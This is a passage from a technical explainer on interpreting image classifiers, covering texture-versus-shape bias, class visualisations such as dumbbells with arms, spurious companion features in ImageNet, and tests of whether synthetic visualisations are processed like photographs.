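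The second objection, based on the earlier pooling calculation, is that averaging over 49 positions gives a texture that fills all of them an advantage over a contour that occupies only a few. This can explain at most part of the result, because VGG-16, which doesn't average over positions, gave the largest share of texture answers.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disturb the overall shape. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also disturbed local shape, the shape of an object's parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose a category by its name instead of an icon.

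The figures below give the accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of the accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
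| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

With basic training, ResNet50 keeps almost 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduces texture, but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

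Both sets of results can be true of the same network. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points to a category for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for elephant and 2 for cat, so the classifier follows texture in every such conflict. An ordinary cat photograph with its texture removed still gets 2 points for cat and none for elephant, so the classifier makes no mistakes. The images by Geirhos and colleagues show which cue the classifier follows when texture and shape conflict, and the altered photographs show how much its accuracy depends on a cue.

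The comparison between cues is not entirely fair, though, because the shuffle was the more severe alteration. Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations on 800 photographs and found that, by their own measure, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A larger loss of accuracy after the shuffle is therefore partly to be expected. The shuffle also adds artificial edges, which account for only some of the loss. In a control with an 8 × 8 grid, drawing only these edges on the photographs reduced the accuracy of the ResNet50 with basic training to 54%, while the full shuffle reduced it to 7%.

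The term "local shape" raises a further difficulty. A 6 × 6 grid divides a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into pieces about 37 pixels wide. A 33 × 33 pixel patch fits inside such a piece in only 5 × 5 of its 37 × 37 possible positions, so the cuts run through about 98% of these patches. BagNet would probably also do badly after the shuffle, although it ignores the arrangement of its patches. A large loss therefore shows that features of roughly this size matter, but not that the network uses their arrangement.

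The two groups also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so many bottles side by side count as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues limit the term to repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. A field of husky eyes is a texture by the first definition, but by the second it also contains a lot of local shape. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call mid-sized features such as eyes texture or shape.

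For recent networks, the claim that texture dominates is much weaker. ConvNeXtV2, ViT and CLIP keep more than 92% of their accuracy when the filter reduces texture, and CLIP comes close to people in every column. A modern training recipe alone raises ResNet50 from 28% to 62% after the 6 × 6 shuffle, so the layout of the layers doesn't determine the result on its own. However, such recipes often blank out or swap parts of the training photographs, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge may have prepared the networks for the shuffle. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 still lose more than three quarters of their accuracy. VGG-16 wasn't in the study, so the older experiments remain the best evidence about it.

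These results are also evidence that repetition in a class visualisation does not necessarily mean the network relies on texture. Transformers produce repetitive images under the Fourier method and MACO, but the ViT in this table loses only 8% of its accuracy when the filter reduces texture. This evidence is only suggestive because the two studies used different sizes of transformer.

### Why dog classes reward fur and colour

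The set of classes is another reason why dog units would respond to fur. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, so a network has to tell breeds apart as well as tell dogs from other objects. Four legs, a tail and the overall shape are similar in most dogs and, like the muzzle in the earlier example, don't help to tell breeds apart, but black spots on white fur separate a dalmatian from nearly every other breed.

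Training concentrates on the rivals that a network confuses. For a photograph labelled a, the rate at which the training error rises with a wrong class's score S_b is equal to that class's probability:

∂error/∂S_b = P_b

If a network gives a husky photograph a probability of 0.4 for Eskimo dog and 0.0001 for dumbbell, training pushes the Eskimo dog score down 4,000 times as strongly as the dumbbell score. Once the network can recognise dogs, most of what it still has to learn from this photograph is how to tell similar breeds apart. Fur length, markings, eye colour and local shape, such as that of the ears and muzzle, can help with this, and things outside the dog, such as snow, may help too.

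A class visualisation doesn't show which of these cues separates the breeds. If a patch of grey-and-white fur scores 40 for the husky unit and 39 for the Eskimo dog unit, then 25 copies in the pooling example raise the husky score by 20.4 but its lead over Eskimo dog by only 0.5. The ascent would fill the image with this fur even if a small difference in the ears distinguished the two breeds much better.

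Indirect evidence suggests that fur matters for particular breeds. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a ResNet50. On average, a class kept 62% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The shuffle reduced accuracy more than the filter in 88% of the classes. They list the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a breed with a wavy coat, among the classes that rely unusually heavily on texture. The zebra is among those that rely unusually little on local shape, which makes sense given its distinctive stripes. Their examples of unusual classes include neither the dalmatian nor the husky, and one retriever is not enough to establish a rule for 120 breeds.

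The average of 62% is also well below the 80% that ResNet50 kept on the 16 broad categories. We would expect this gap if fine distinctions depend more on texture. But a ResNet50 had classified most of the photographs for the 16 categories with great confidence, so they may have been easier.

### Why a missing outline proves little

A dog's outline is visible only against a background, which takes up space that gradient ascent could fill with fur. Suppose a dog unit's activation rises by 40/49, or about 0.8, for each of the 49 positions that contains fur, and by another 5 if the fur forms the outline of a dog. Compared with an image filled with fur, a complete dog gains 5 for its outline but loses about 0.8 for each position without fur.

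| Image | Positions with fur | Points for fur | Points for outline | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dog | 16 | 13.1 | 5 | 18.1 |
| Same fur, scrambled | 16 | 13.1 | 0 | 13.1 |
| Fur everywhere | 49 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The ascent would produce the image with fur everywhere, which contains no outline. Yet in a photograph the outline raises the score as much as six patches of fur do, and scrambling the dog reduces the score by more than a quarter. In that sense the unit detects the outline, but the class visualisation does not show it.

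Comparing the first two rows of the example would reveal whether the class unit uses shape, because they contain the same amount of fur and differ only in its arrangement. A class visualisation has no such counterpart, so one can't tell from the husky image alone whether its scattered eyes and muzzles would have scored higher as a complete face.

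## Arms on dumbbells: objects that accompany the class

Some class visualisations also contain things that aren't part of the class, such as the arms in the dumbbell images that Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google published in June 2015.

The 2015 Google blog post "Inceptionism: Going Deeper into Neural Networks" used class visualisations to check what a network had learned. A fork, for example, needs a handle and two to four tines, but it can have any colour and point in any direction. Training on photographs of forks doesn't guarantee that a network learns this distinction, and an image made for the fork class may help to check. The post gives the dumbbell as an example of failure. The images made for that class do contain dumbbells, but none seemed complete without "a muscular weightlifter there to lift them". According to the post, the network had "failed to completely distill the essence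 of a dumbbell", perhaps because it had "never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it".

These images are separate from the 2013 dumbbell image, which Simonyan and colleagues made from their own network with only a penalty on contrast. The Google team's method also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, and they identified their network only as "one neural net we designed". In their post, they gave no class scores and reported no test on photographs, so the explanation they introduced with "maybe" remained a guess.

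### What the arms could mean

Someone who sees these images could draw three conclusions, each of which needs its own test.

| Conclusion | Test |
|---|---|
| The training photographs often contain arms | Count the arms in dumbbell photographs and in photographs of other classes |
| An arm raises the dumbbell score | Cover the arm in photographs of dumbbells and compare the scores |
| The network needs an arm, or mistakes one for a dumbbell | Try photographs of dumbbells without arms, and of arms without dumbbells |

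The images mainly support the conclusion that an arm raises the dumbbell score. The shape of an arm, like the shape of the team's banana, must come from the network, and gradient ascent favours changes that raise the score. But the images don't show how much an arm adds to the score, or whether it adds anything in photographs.

Whether the network relies on arms depends on how much the dumbbell and the arm each add to the dumbbell score. Suppose that both contributions are fixed and that the highest score of any other class is always 9.

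| Contributions | Score with both | Dumbbell alone | Arm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell 12, arm 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Dumbbell 7, arm 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Dumbbell 7, arm 12 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

A synthetic image of a dumbbell with an arm doesn't show how much each contributes to the class score. If the dumbbell contributes 12 points and the arm 4, the network recognises a dumbbell on its own and doesn't mistake a bare arm for one. If each contributes 7, it needs both. If the dumbbell contributes 7 and the arm 12, it misses a dumbbell on its own and assigns a bare arm to the dumbbell class. In all three cases, the network recognises a dumbbell in somebody's hand, and gradient ascent can raise the class score by adding an arm. An image without arms wouldn't show that arms contribute nothing, because a prior that favours natural-looking images can hide a companion object.

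Counting arms is the easiest of the tests. The class has at most 1,300 training photographs, and a random sample of 200 would give the share with arms to within about 7 percentage points. The share among dumbbells isn't enough, though, because training rewards differences between classes. Take a classifier that knows only whether a photograph contains an arm. By Bayes' rule, an arm changes the logarithm of the odds of "dumbbell" against another class b by

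log [P(arm | dumbbell) / P(arm | b)]

If arms appear in 60% of dumbbell photographs and 10% of dalmatian photographs, finding an arm adds log 6, or about 1.8, to the dumbbell's lead over the dalmatian, and finding none subtracts about 0.8. If 60% of barbell photographs also contain arms, an arm doesn't help tell dumbbells from barbells. If the "maybe" were literally true, this classifier would rule out a dumbbell whenever it found no arm.

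So a network can use arms to detect dumbbells without any fault in its training procedure. Even a classifier with correct probabilities for these photographs would take arms into account. It would go wrong only on photographs from elsewhere, such as pictures of dumbbells on a rack.

### Hands, fences and cutlery

Carloni found similar accompanying objects in class visualisations from Inception-V3, a later Google network. The images for hammer, nail, screw and knot contain what look like fingers, hands and arms, and the plate image contains forks, knives and glasses. The llama and zebra images contain fences, some of diamond-shaped wire and others of wooden slats. Carloni attributes the fences to photographs from zoos.

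The thesis shows a few llama photographs with fences beside the llama visualisation, but includes no count of the fences in the training set and no test of the network on a llama in an open field or on an empty enclosure. Carloni accepts that such visualisations can't prove that a unit has learned a particular concept and treats them as pointers to possible biases, which seems right. It is a good hypothesis that fences raise the llama score, but zebra images contain fences too, so a fence may do little to separate llamas from other zoo animals.

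A person can also recognise that the fence isn't part of the llama only because they know what a llama looks like. This matters in Carloni's medical experiments, where a VGG-16 retrained on chest X-rays told male from female patients with 95.81% accuracy, but its class visualisations were too abstract to reveal which cue it used.

### The husky, the wolf and the snow

A well-known result about huskies and snow doesn't concern an ImageNet class unit, although it can look like another case of this kind. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs they had chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They made the classifier bad on purpose, to find out whether explanations would help people notice what was wrong with it.

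The classifier used snow as the sign of a wolf, so it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf. This was shown with LIME, a method that explains the prediction for a single photograph rather than visualising a class. LIME hides various parts of the photograph and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. For the husky, it marked the snow as the reason for the answer "wolf".

The experiment shows that a classifier can learn to use the background when its training photographs allow it. It is not evidence that snow raises the score of ImageNet's husky unit. Snow may well do so, since huskies pull sledges, but one would have to test this the same way as the arm and the dumbbell.

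### A baseball among the sharks

Carter (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, describes a case in which researchers did go from a synthetic image to a test on a photograph. An activation atlas is a map of many small synthetic images. For one layer of InceptionV1, which is another name for GoogLeNet, the researchers made it as follows:

1. Run a million photographs through the network and record the layer's activations at one random position in each.
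2. Arrange these lists of activations on a plane so that similar ones are close together.
3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the lists within each cell.
4. Compute a synthetic image for each average.

"Activation Atlas" includes atlases for single classes, limited to the activations that the network most often uses to recognise the class. The atlas for red fox contains pointed ears and white snouts in red fur, but also woods and snow. The one for ibex contains horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides.

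The atlas for great white shark shows water and triangular fins, as expected, and something that looks like a baseball. The researchers suspected that the network confuses the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's open mouth. To test this, they pasted part of a baseball picture into a photograph that the network had classified as a grey whale, and the classification changed to great white shark.

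The baseball reversed the sign of S_shark − S_whale, so it affected both a synthetic image and the choice between two classes. But this is a single photograph, and the patch also covered part of it. Pasting in a ball without red stitching would show whether the stitching made the difference. Even so, the synthetic images led to a correct prediction that few people would have made without them.

The case also weakens the inference from arms in an image to arms in the training photographs. Baseballs presumably don't appear next to sharks, so counting the objects that accompany sharks in photographs would not have identified them. If the researchers are right, the baseball raises the shark score because it resembles part of a shark. An object that looks out of place in a class visualisation may therefore resemble part of the class instead of accompanying it, and the only way to tell is to check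 the training photographs.

### Five hidden units for every class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for companion objects systematically. They started from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which makes synthetic images easier to read, and examined the 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. For class c, they ranked each unit j by

w_cj × (average of h_j)

where w_cj is the unit's weight in the class score and the average covers the training photographs that the network assigns to c. The product is the unit's average contribution to the class score.

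They kept the five highest-ranking units for each class and asked crowd workers what these units respond to. For each unit, the workers saw the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the photographs that gradient ascent had altered to activate the unit more strongly. The altered copies helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. One heatmap, for example, covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered photograph showed that the unit responds to the wires. Five workers judged each unit, and a majority decided whether its feature was part of the object ("core") or belonged to the background or a separate object ("spurious").

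In 232 classes, workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 of the classes had at least one spurious feature. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the survey to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features out of 5,000. These occurred in 357 classes, and in 15 of those all five features were spurious.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) lists these 15 classes, which include snorkel, dog sled, volleyball and horizontal bar, but not dumbbell. Workers must therefore have judged that at least one of the dumbbell's five leading units responds to the dumbbell itself. This is some evidence against the idea that ImageNet networks recognise dumbbells only by arms, though it comes from a different network than Google's.

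Singla and Feizi then measured how much ordinary networks depend on these regions. They considered blacking the regions out, but networks haven't learned from photographs with black holes, so a loss of accuracy might come from the hole itself. Instead they added noise:

I + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here z is random noise, m is the heatmap with values between 0 and 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. At σ = 0.25, people can still easily recognise what the photograph shows. For each feature, the experiment uses the 65 photographs of the class that activate the unit most.

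An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region did at least 20 points more damage than noise on some core region. This criterion is lenient because a class can meet it even if only one of its core features matters little. Across all classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

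These figures suggest that the surroundings affect the answer as much as the object does, but noise is an imperfect test of this. It distorts the water without removing it, and it adds its own texture. If noisy water resembles gravel, the score of another class may rise and cause a mistake, even if clean water contributes little to the drake score. The test also doesn't show whether the network would classify a lake without a duck as a drake.

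### Feeders without hummingbirds

For that, one needs photographs of the companion alone. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, collected such photographs after first reading the companions off synthetic images. They also used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, but instead of examining single units they split each class score into components:

S_c(I) = Σ_l α_l(I) + constant

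To obtain the components, they multiplied each activation in the last hidden layer by its weight for the class, which gives 2,048 contributions to the score. Among the training photographs of a class, some contributions rise and fall together, for example because they all respond to a bird feeder. Principal component analysis finds these groups, and α_l(I) is the amount that component l adds to the score of image I. They then searched for companion objects in four steps:

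1. For each of the 128 components that vary most, start from a plain grey image and use gradient ascent to increase α_l, staying within a fixed distance of the grey image.
2. Keep the ten components whose synthetic images have the highest probability for the class.
3. Compare each synthetic image with the five training photographs in which the component is strongest, and with heatmaps.
4. Mark the component as spurious if the synthetic image mainly shows something outside the class, the five photographs consistently contain it, and the heatmaps mostly miss the object itself.

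Starting from a grey image is better than altering a photograph, because a feeder in an altered photograph may have been there already. One researcher spent about 45 seconds on each class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

For the hummingbird, one component's synthetic image contains a bird feeder and no hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues also checked the training photographs and found a feeder in 15% of them and part of one in another 15%. The dumbbell case lacks such a count. The hummingbird unit learned to respond to feeders although most of its training photographs contain none, so the dumbbell unit could have learned to respond to arms even if some dumbbell photographs had no arms. The 2015 suggestion that arms may have been in every dumbbell photograph therefore seems stronger than necessary.

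The team searched a collection of nine million pictures, and Flickr where necessary, for photographs of the companion object alone. They found feeders without hummingbirds that the robust network and three ordinary ones all classified as a hummingbird. Some of these feeders had bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. All four networks also classified some photographs of graffiti as a freight car, plants as a koala, and jets of water as a fireboat.

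This is much stronger evidence than a synthetic image, because the photographs are real and three of the networks had ordinary training. For these classes, a companion object can be enough for the network to choose the class. The photographs don't show how often this happens, because the team deliberately kept pictures that the networks got wrong. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features, and includes only pictures for which at least two of the four networks chose the class. The team also picked the 100 features from the 322, so we don't know how many of the companions in the synthetic images would have passed the test.

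The dataset is better suited to comparing networks. Neuhaus and colleagues calculated how often a real photograph of the class receives a higher class probability than a photograph of the companion alone. A value of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 means the probability doesn't separate the two kinds of photograph. The table gives the average over the 100 features.

| Network | Training | Average |
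|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | 1,000 classes | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | first the larger ImageNet collection, then 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | first the larger ImageNet collection, then 1,000 classes | 0.917 |

The larger collection has separate categories for bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags, so a network trained on it should be less likely to treat a feeder as evidence for a hummingbird. The robust ResNet50 does worst by far. This may be partly because the team used its components to find the photographs, which would favour pictures that mislead this network in particular. But the gap is also a reason not to judge an ordinary network by a robust one's images.

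The components offer another test that needs no new photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues removed each spurious component's positive contribution from the class score:

S_c(I) − Σ_l max(α_l(I), 0)

where the sum covers only the spurious components. For the robust network, the average in the table rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The components that they had identified with the help of synthetic images therefore did contribute to the mistakes.

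Some of the lost accuracy came from classes such as puck and balance beam. Test photographs are usually cropped at the edges before they reach the network, and in these classes the crop often removes the object itself, leaving only what accompanies it. Random cropping is also common during training, so a network may receive a picture of a bare arm labelled "dumbbell" even if every original photograph contains a dumbbell.

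### Searching with words

DEXTER searches for what activates a class unit by changing the words of a text prompt instead of pixels. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes an image from it. The classifier's probability for the class then guides the choice of new words. Another language model describes the finished images and writes a report on which features the classifier seems to use.

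Carnemolla and colleagues applied this to the robust ResNet-50 on 15 classes whose leading features were all spurious and 15 whose leading features were all core. They first generated images with Stable Diffusion using only the class name. The network correctly classified 86.4% of the images for the core-feature classes, but only 43.1% for the spurious-feature classes. This gap would be expected if the network relies on accompanying objects to recognise classes like dog sled, where none of the five leading features includes a sled. Stable Diffusion may also be worse at drawing the objects in the spurious-feature classes.

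To check that the reports weren't invented, Carnemolla and colleagues took the most prominent cue from each one, added it to the prompt, and generated 100 new images per class. The average share of images assigned to the right class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. The share rose in 20 classes, stayed the same in 7 that had already reached 100%, and fell in 3. It rose by 81 percentage points for the miniskirt class. For the rifle class, adding the report's cue, people in dark clothing, lowered the share by 17 points, so the report was wrong about that class.

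The increase shows that most of the cues help, but not why. A generator given the words "space bar" might draw a bar in outer space until the prompt mentions a keyboard. The extra words would then improve the drawing of the object, and the classifier might not be using the companion object. With any generator, a hand beside a dumbbell could also come from the generator's training pictures instead of the dumbbell unit.

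*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs even less access to the network. It uses only the class probabilities, so it also works on a commercial system that hides its weights. After each image, language models rewrite the prompt according to whether the probability rose or fell. For the snorkel class of a ResNet50, the search often arrived at water, waves and sea animals instead of the snorkel. For the space bar class of a transformer, ViT-B/16, it arrived at people typing, whether or not the key was visible.

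If the network labels a picture of a fish in the sea "snorkel", this is the same kind of mistake as with the feeder and the hummingbird. However, these generated images are selected examples, and the paper gives no rates for them. The search also depends on cues that have names. It failed on the howler monkey, whose photographs often contain dense foliage with subtle textures that are hard to describe. Gradient ascent on pixels can produce such a texture without needing a name for it, but a person then has to notice it and recognise it as foliage.

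## Whether the network treats the images as it treats photographs

The baseball patch and the feeders without hummingbirds each tested one feature on photographs. A more general test of step 3, the claim that the pattern in a class visualisation also raises the score in photographs, is to compare how the network processes the two kinds of image. If a husky visualisation and husky photographs reach a high husky score through the same hidden units, the visualisation may well show what matters in the photographs, but if the units differ, it may reveal little about how the network recognises a husky in a photograph.

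Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues made this comparison in *Don't trust your eyes*. They also showed that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes, falling from 69.1% to 68.7% in one case. Few networks are likely to have been altered in this way, so the result for an ordinary network matters more.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

The experiment uses the class units of Inception-V1, or GoogLeNet, because their labels fix what each unit is for. It has five steps:

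1. Choose ten classes at random and make ten visualisations for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*.
2. Collect ImageNet validation photographs and leave out those that the network misclassifies.
3. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in each of its 138 layers and sub-layers.
4. In each layer, compute the rank correlation between the activations for two images. Do this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs of photographs from different classes, and pairs of a visualisation and a photograph of its class.
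5. Average each kind of pair and put the result for the visualisations on a common scale.

A rank correlation compares the order of the activations and ignores their size, which suits class visualisations because their activations are often much larger than those of photographs. Suppose a layer has four activations, (0, 1, 5, 2) for one image and (0, 2, 9, 1) for another. Their ranks are (1, 2, 4, 3) and (1, 3, 4, 2), and the correlation between the ranks is 0.8. It would be 1 if the orders were identical, −1 if reversed, and about 0 if unrelated. The ordinary correlation and the cosine similarity led to the same conclusion.

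The scaled similarity in a layer is

(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

where r_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of their class, r_same the average for two photographs of one class, and r_diff the average for photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that a husky visualisation resembles husky photographs as much as they resemble each other. At 0, the resemblance is no greater than that between photographs of a husky and a pizza. For example, if r_same is 0.30, r_diff is 0.20 and r_vis is 0.22, the scaled similarity is 0.2.

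The scaled similarity stays near 0 through the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers and rises only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how networks process photographs.

The sample is small because the calculation is slow. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, and the authors estimate that comparing all 1,000 classes would take about 1,800 years. They therefore used only every fifth pair of a visualisation and a photograph, or at most 1,000 pairs per layer. They also smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers, so it shows the broad trend better than the value for any one layer.

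### Why the middle layers matter more than the early ones

Low similarity in the early layers matters little. These layers respond to edges, colours and fine patterns, which a husky visualisation doesn't need to share with a photograph of a husky in a garden. *Don't trust your eyes* accepts this. The scale is also less reliable there, because early layers separate classes poorly, so r_same is likely to be close to r_diff. The authors left out layers in which the two differ by less than 0.01, but if the difference is 0.02, a change of 0.01 in r_vis still moves the scaled similarity by 0.5.

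Evidence from the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because *Feature Visualization* describes units there that respond to parts of objects, such as a dog's head. If a husky visualisation gets its score from muzzles and eyes, it should activate many of the units that muzzles and eyes activate in photographs.

The rise in the last third is weaker evidence for the visualisations than it may seem. The class score depends only on the last hidden layer, so an ascent that raises the husky score has to activate units with positive husky weights. Husky photographs activate many of the same units, but they may do so through different features. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer computes a + b, where a responds to fur and b to a pattern of fine curls. Either feature can activate the unit.

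| Image | a, fur | b, curls | Unit in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky photograph | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Husky visualisation | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last hidden layer responds similarly to the two images, but the layer before it doesn't. Someone who concluded from the curls in the visualisation that the network recognises huskies by their curls would be wrong about every photograph in which b is zero. Step 3 would fail, and similarity in the last layer wouldn't reveal this.

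The late rise may not occur in every network either. Görgün and colleagues used t-SNE to map the activations in ResNet50's last hidden layer for five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters, but the Fourier method's images for all five breeds collapsed to a single point away from them. Distances on a t-SNE map are only a rough guide, but the result fits the earlier finding that ResNet50 assigns most of its Fourier images to the wrong class.

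### Other reasons for low similarity

A low correlation doesn't prove that an image and a photograph excite the class unit for different reasons. The correlation gives every activation in a layer equal weight, whether or not it affects the class score. Suppose a layer has six units and only the first affects the husky score. A photograph gives the activations (3, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0) and a visualisation gives (9, 0, 1, 2, 4, 5). The rank correlation is −0.66 because the other five units respond to different backgrounds, but the same unit produces the husky score in both images. Weighting each activation by its contribution to the class score would distinguish this case from the one with the curls.

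Differences in position may also lower the correlation. The largest layer's 802,816 activations come from 64 filters at 112 × 112 positions, and the correlation compares them position by position. If a visualisation has muzzles all over it and a photograph has one in the middle, the activations differ at most positions even though the same filters respond to the muzzles. The dog's position also varies between photographs of huskies, but photographers tend to put the subject near the centre. Inception-V1 averages over positions just before the class scores, which removes this source of disagreement at the end of the network and could explain part of the late rise. Averaging each filter's activations over all positions before computing the correlation would test this.

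A reviewer of the paper suggested that any unusual image might show low similarity, so the authors recomputed the two reference values, r_same and r_diff, with photographs from other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but networks are about 10% to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside the 1,000 classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than visualisations resemble ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The authors conclude that a simple shift in the kind of image can't explain the low similarity, though they allow that visualisations may differ more from ImageNet photographs than NINCO photographs do.

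This control doesn't quite answer the objection, because it compares the new photographs with each other, whereas the original check compares visualisations with photographs from ImageNet. Images of one unusual kind, such as husky drawings or husky visualisations, may resemble each other closely and still differ from ordinary photographs. A fairer control would compare husky drawings with husky photographs. If the drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers but the network still recognised them, the visualisations' score near 0 would be less damaging.

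The result remains a serious problem for step 3. It concerns ordinary class visualisations in an unaltered network, and anyone relying on such an image now needs a reason to think that the hidden units it shares with photographs are the important ones. But the evidence comes from ten classes, one network and one method of visualisation, and the authors note that other networks might give different results.

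### What passing the check would mean

*Don't trust your eyes* describes the check as necessary but not sufficient. Failing it is evidence against a visualisation, but a visualisation can pass and still mislead. Its example is a unit that responds to grass and not to cows, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A visualisation with realistic cows on grass would activate much the same units as the photographs and pass, but a person would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows. A lifelike picture of a dumbbell in somebody's hand would mislead in the same way if only the hand raised the score.

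The photographs that activate a unit most strongly also pass this check automatically, since they are photographs. The check therefore can't distinguish between explanations that are equally natural.

This matters for newer methods, many of which use photographs to make their images more natural. The paper recommends that anyone who proposes a new method should run the check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so. The method starts from a photograph I₀ and maximises

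S_c(τ(I)) − λ‖f_ℓ(τ(I)) − f_ℓ(τ(I₀))‖

where f_ℓ(I) is the list of activations in a chosen layer ℓ, and τ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. The penalty keeps the activations in that layer close to those of the photograph while the class score rises. Layers near the start of the network worked best. A penalty on the pixels themselves produced only faint patterns spread over the image, and a penalty on a late layer allowed distortions.

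The researchers measured the ordinary correlation between activations and averaged it over all layers. Conventional visualisations did poorly, which supports the earlier result. The accentuated images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other, so the researchers call them "supernatural".

Such a score is less remarkable than it sounds, because a synthetic image can score higher than real photographs by exaggerating what they share, including any companion object. Suppose the activations for each photograph of a class are the sum of a common part, which all photographs of the class share, and an individual part, and that the two parts are uncorrelated and equal in variance. The activations for two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If the ascent doubles the common part of one photograph and leaves its individual part alone, its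 correlation with another photograph rises to 0.63.

The method also passes partly by design, because it starts from a photograph and the penalty keeps one layer's activations close to that photograph's. The penalty seems to matter more than the starting image. With λ = 0, the ascent still started from a photograph but drifted away from photographs and towards something like a conventional visualisation. The ascents that Nguyen and colleagues started from averaged photographs may have drifted in the same way, since no penalty kept the network's activations close to those of the starting images.

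*Feature Accentuation* shows how an image can look natural and still mislead. The researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the scores of the classes that the photograph suppressed most, including school bus. An observer who saw school bus features in the result could easily conclude that the network had detected something similar in the iguana, but the ascent had added those features. The researchers therefore combine the method with a map of the regions that affect the score in the original photograph. They also caution that realistic images don't guarantee good explanations.

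VITAL matches its images' activations to those of photographs, so the network would treat them like photographs partly because of how they are made. On the t-SNE map of dog breeds, VITAL's images fell in the centre of the right clusters. DeepInversion's images also fell in the right clusters, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them. The network can therefore treat an image like a photograph even when it doesn't look like one to a person.

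A network may also treat realistic synthetic images differently from photographs. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compares the responses of hidden units to photographs and to images from the generator Stable Diffusion. On one activation-based measure, the photograph scored higher in 98.4% of 316 pairs when text guided the generator, and in 75.7% of 292 pairs when structure guided it. These images are not class visualisations, but the results suggest that even when a generator's images look realistic, researchers still need to check whether the network treats them as it treats photographs.

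The field is still far from having a standard test. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside image generators, relies on visual comparison because there is "still no accepted metric for human interpretability". *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies gradient ascent to a model that predicts brain activity. The resulting synthetic image raised the predicted activity of a brain area that responds to faces about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

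### What a maximum and a minimum reveal

Even if a visualisation passed the check, it would show only one image with a high score. *Don't trust your eyes* includes a theorem about how much such an image can reveal. The theorem concerns a function f that takes any image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and gives a number between 0 and 1, such as a class probability or a rescaled class score.

The user receives the images with the highest and lowest values of f(I), along with both values, with no error from the search. This is a better position than in practice. The user can then apply any rule to predict f(I) for other images. If they guess the midpoint between the two values for every image, the error is never more than half the range.

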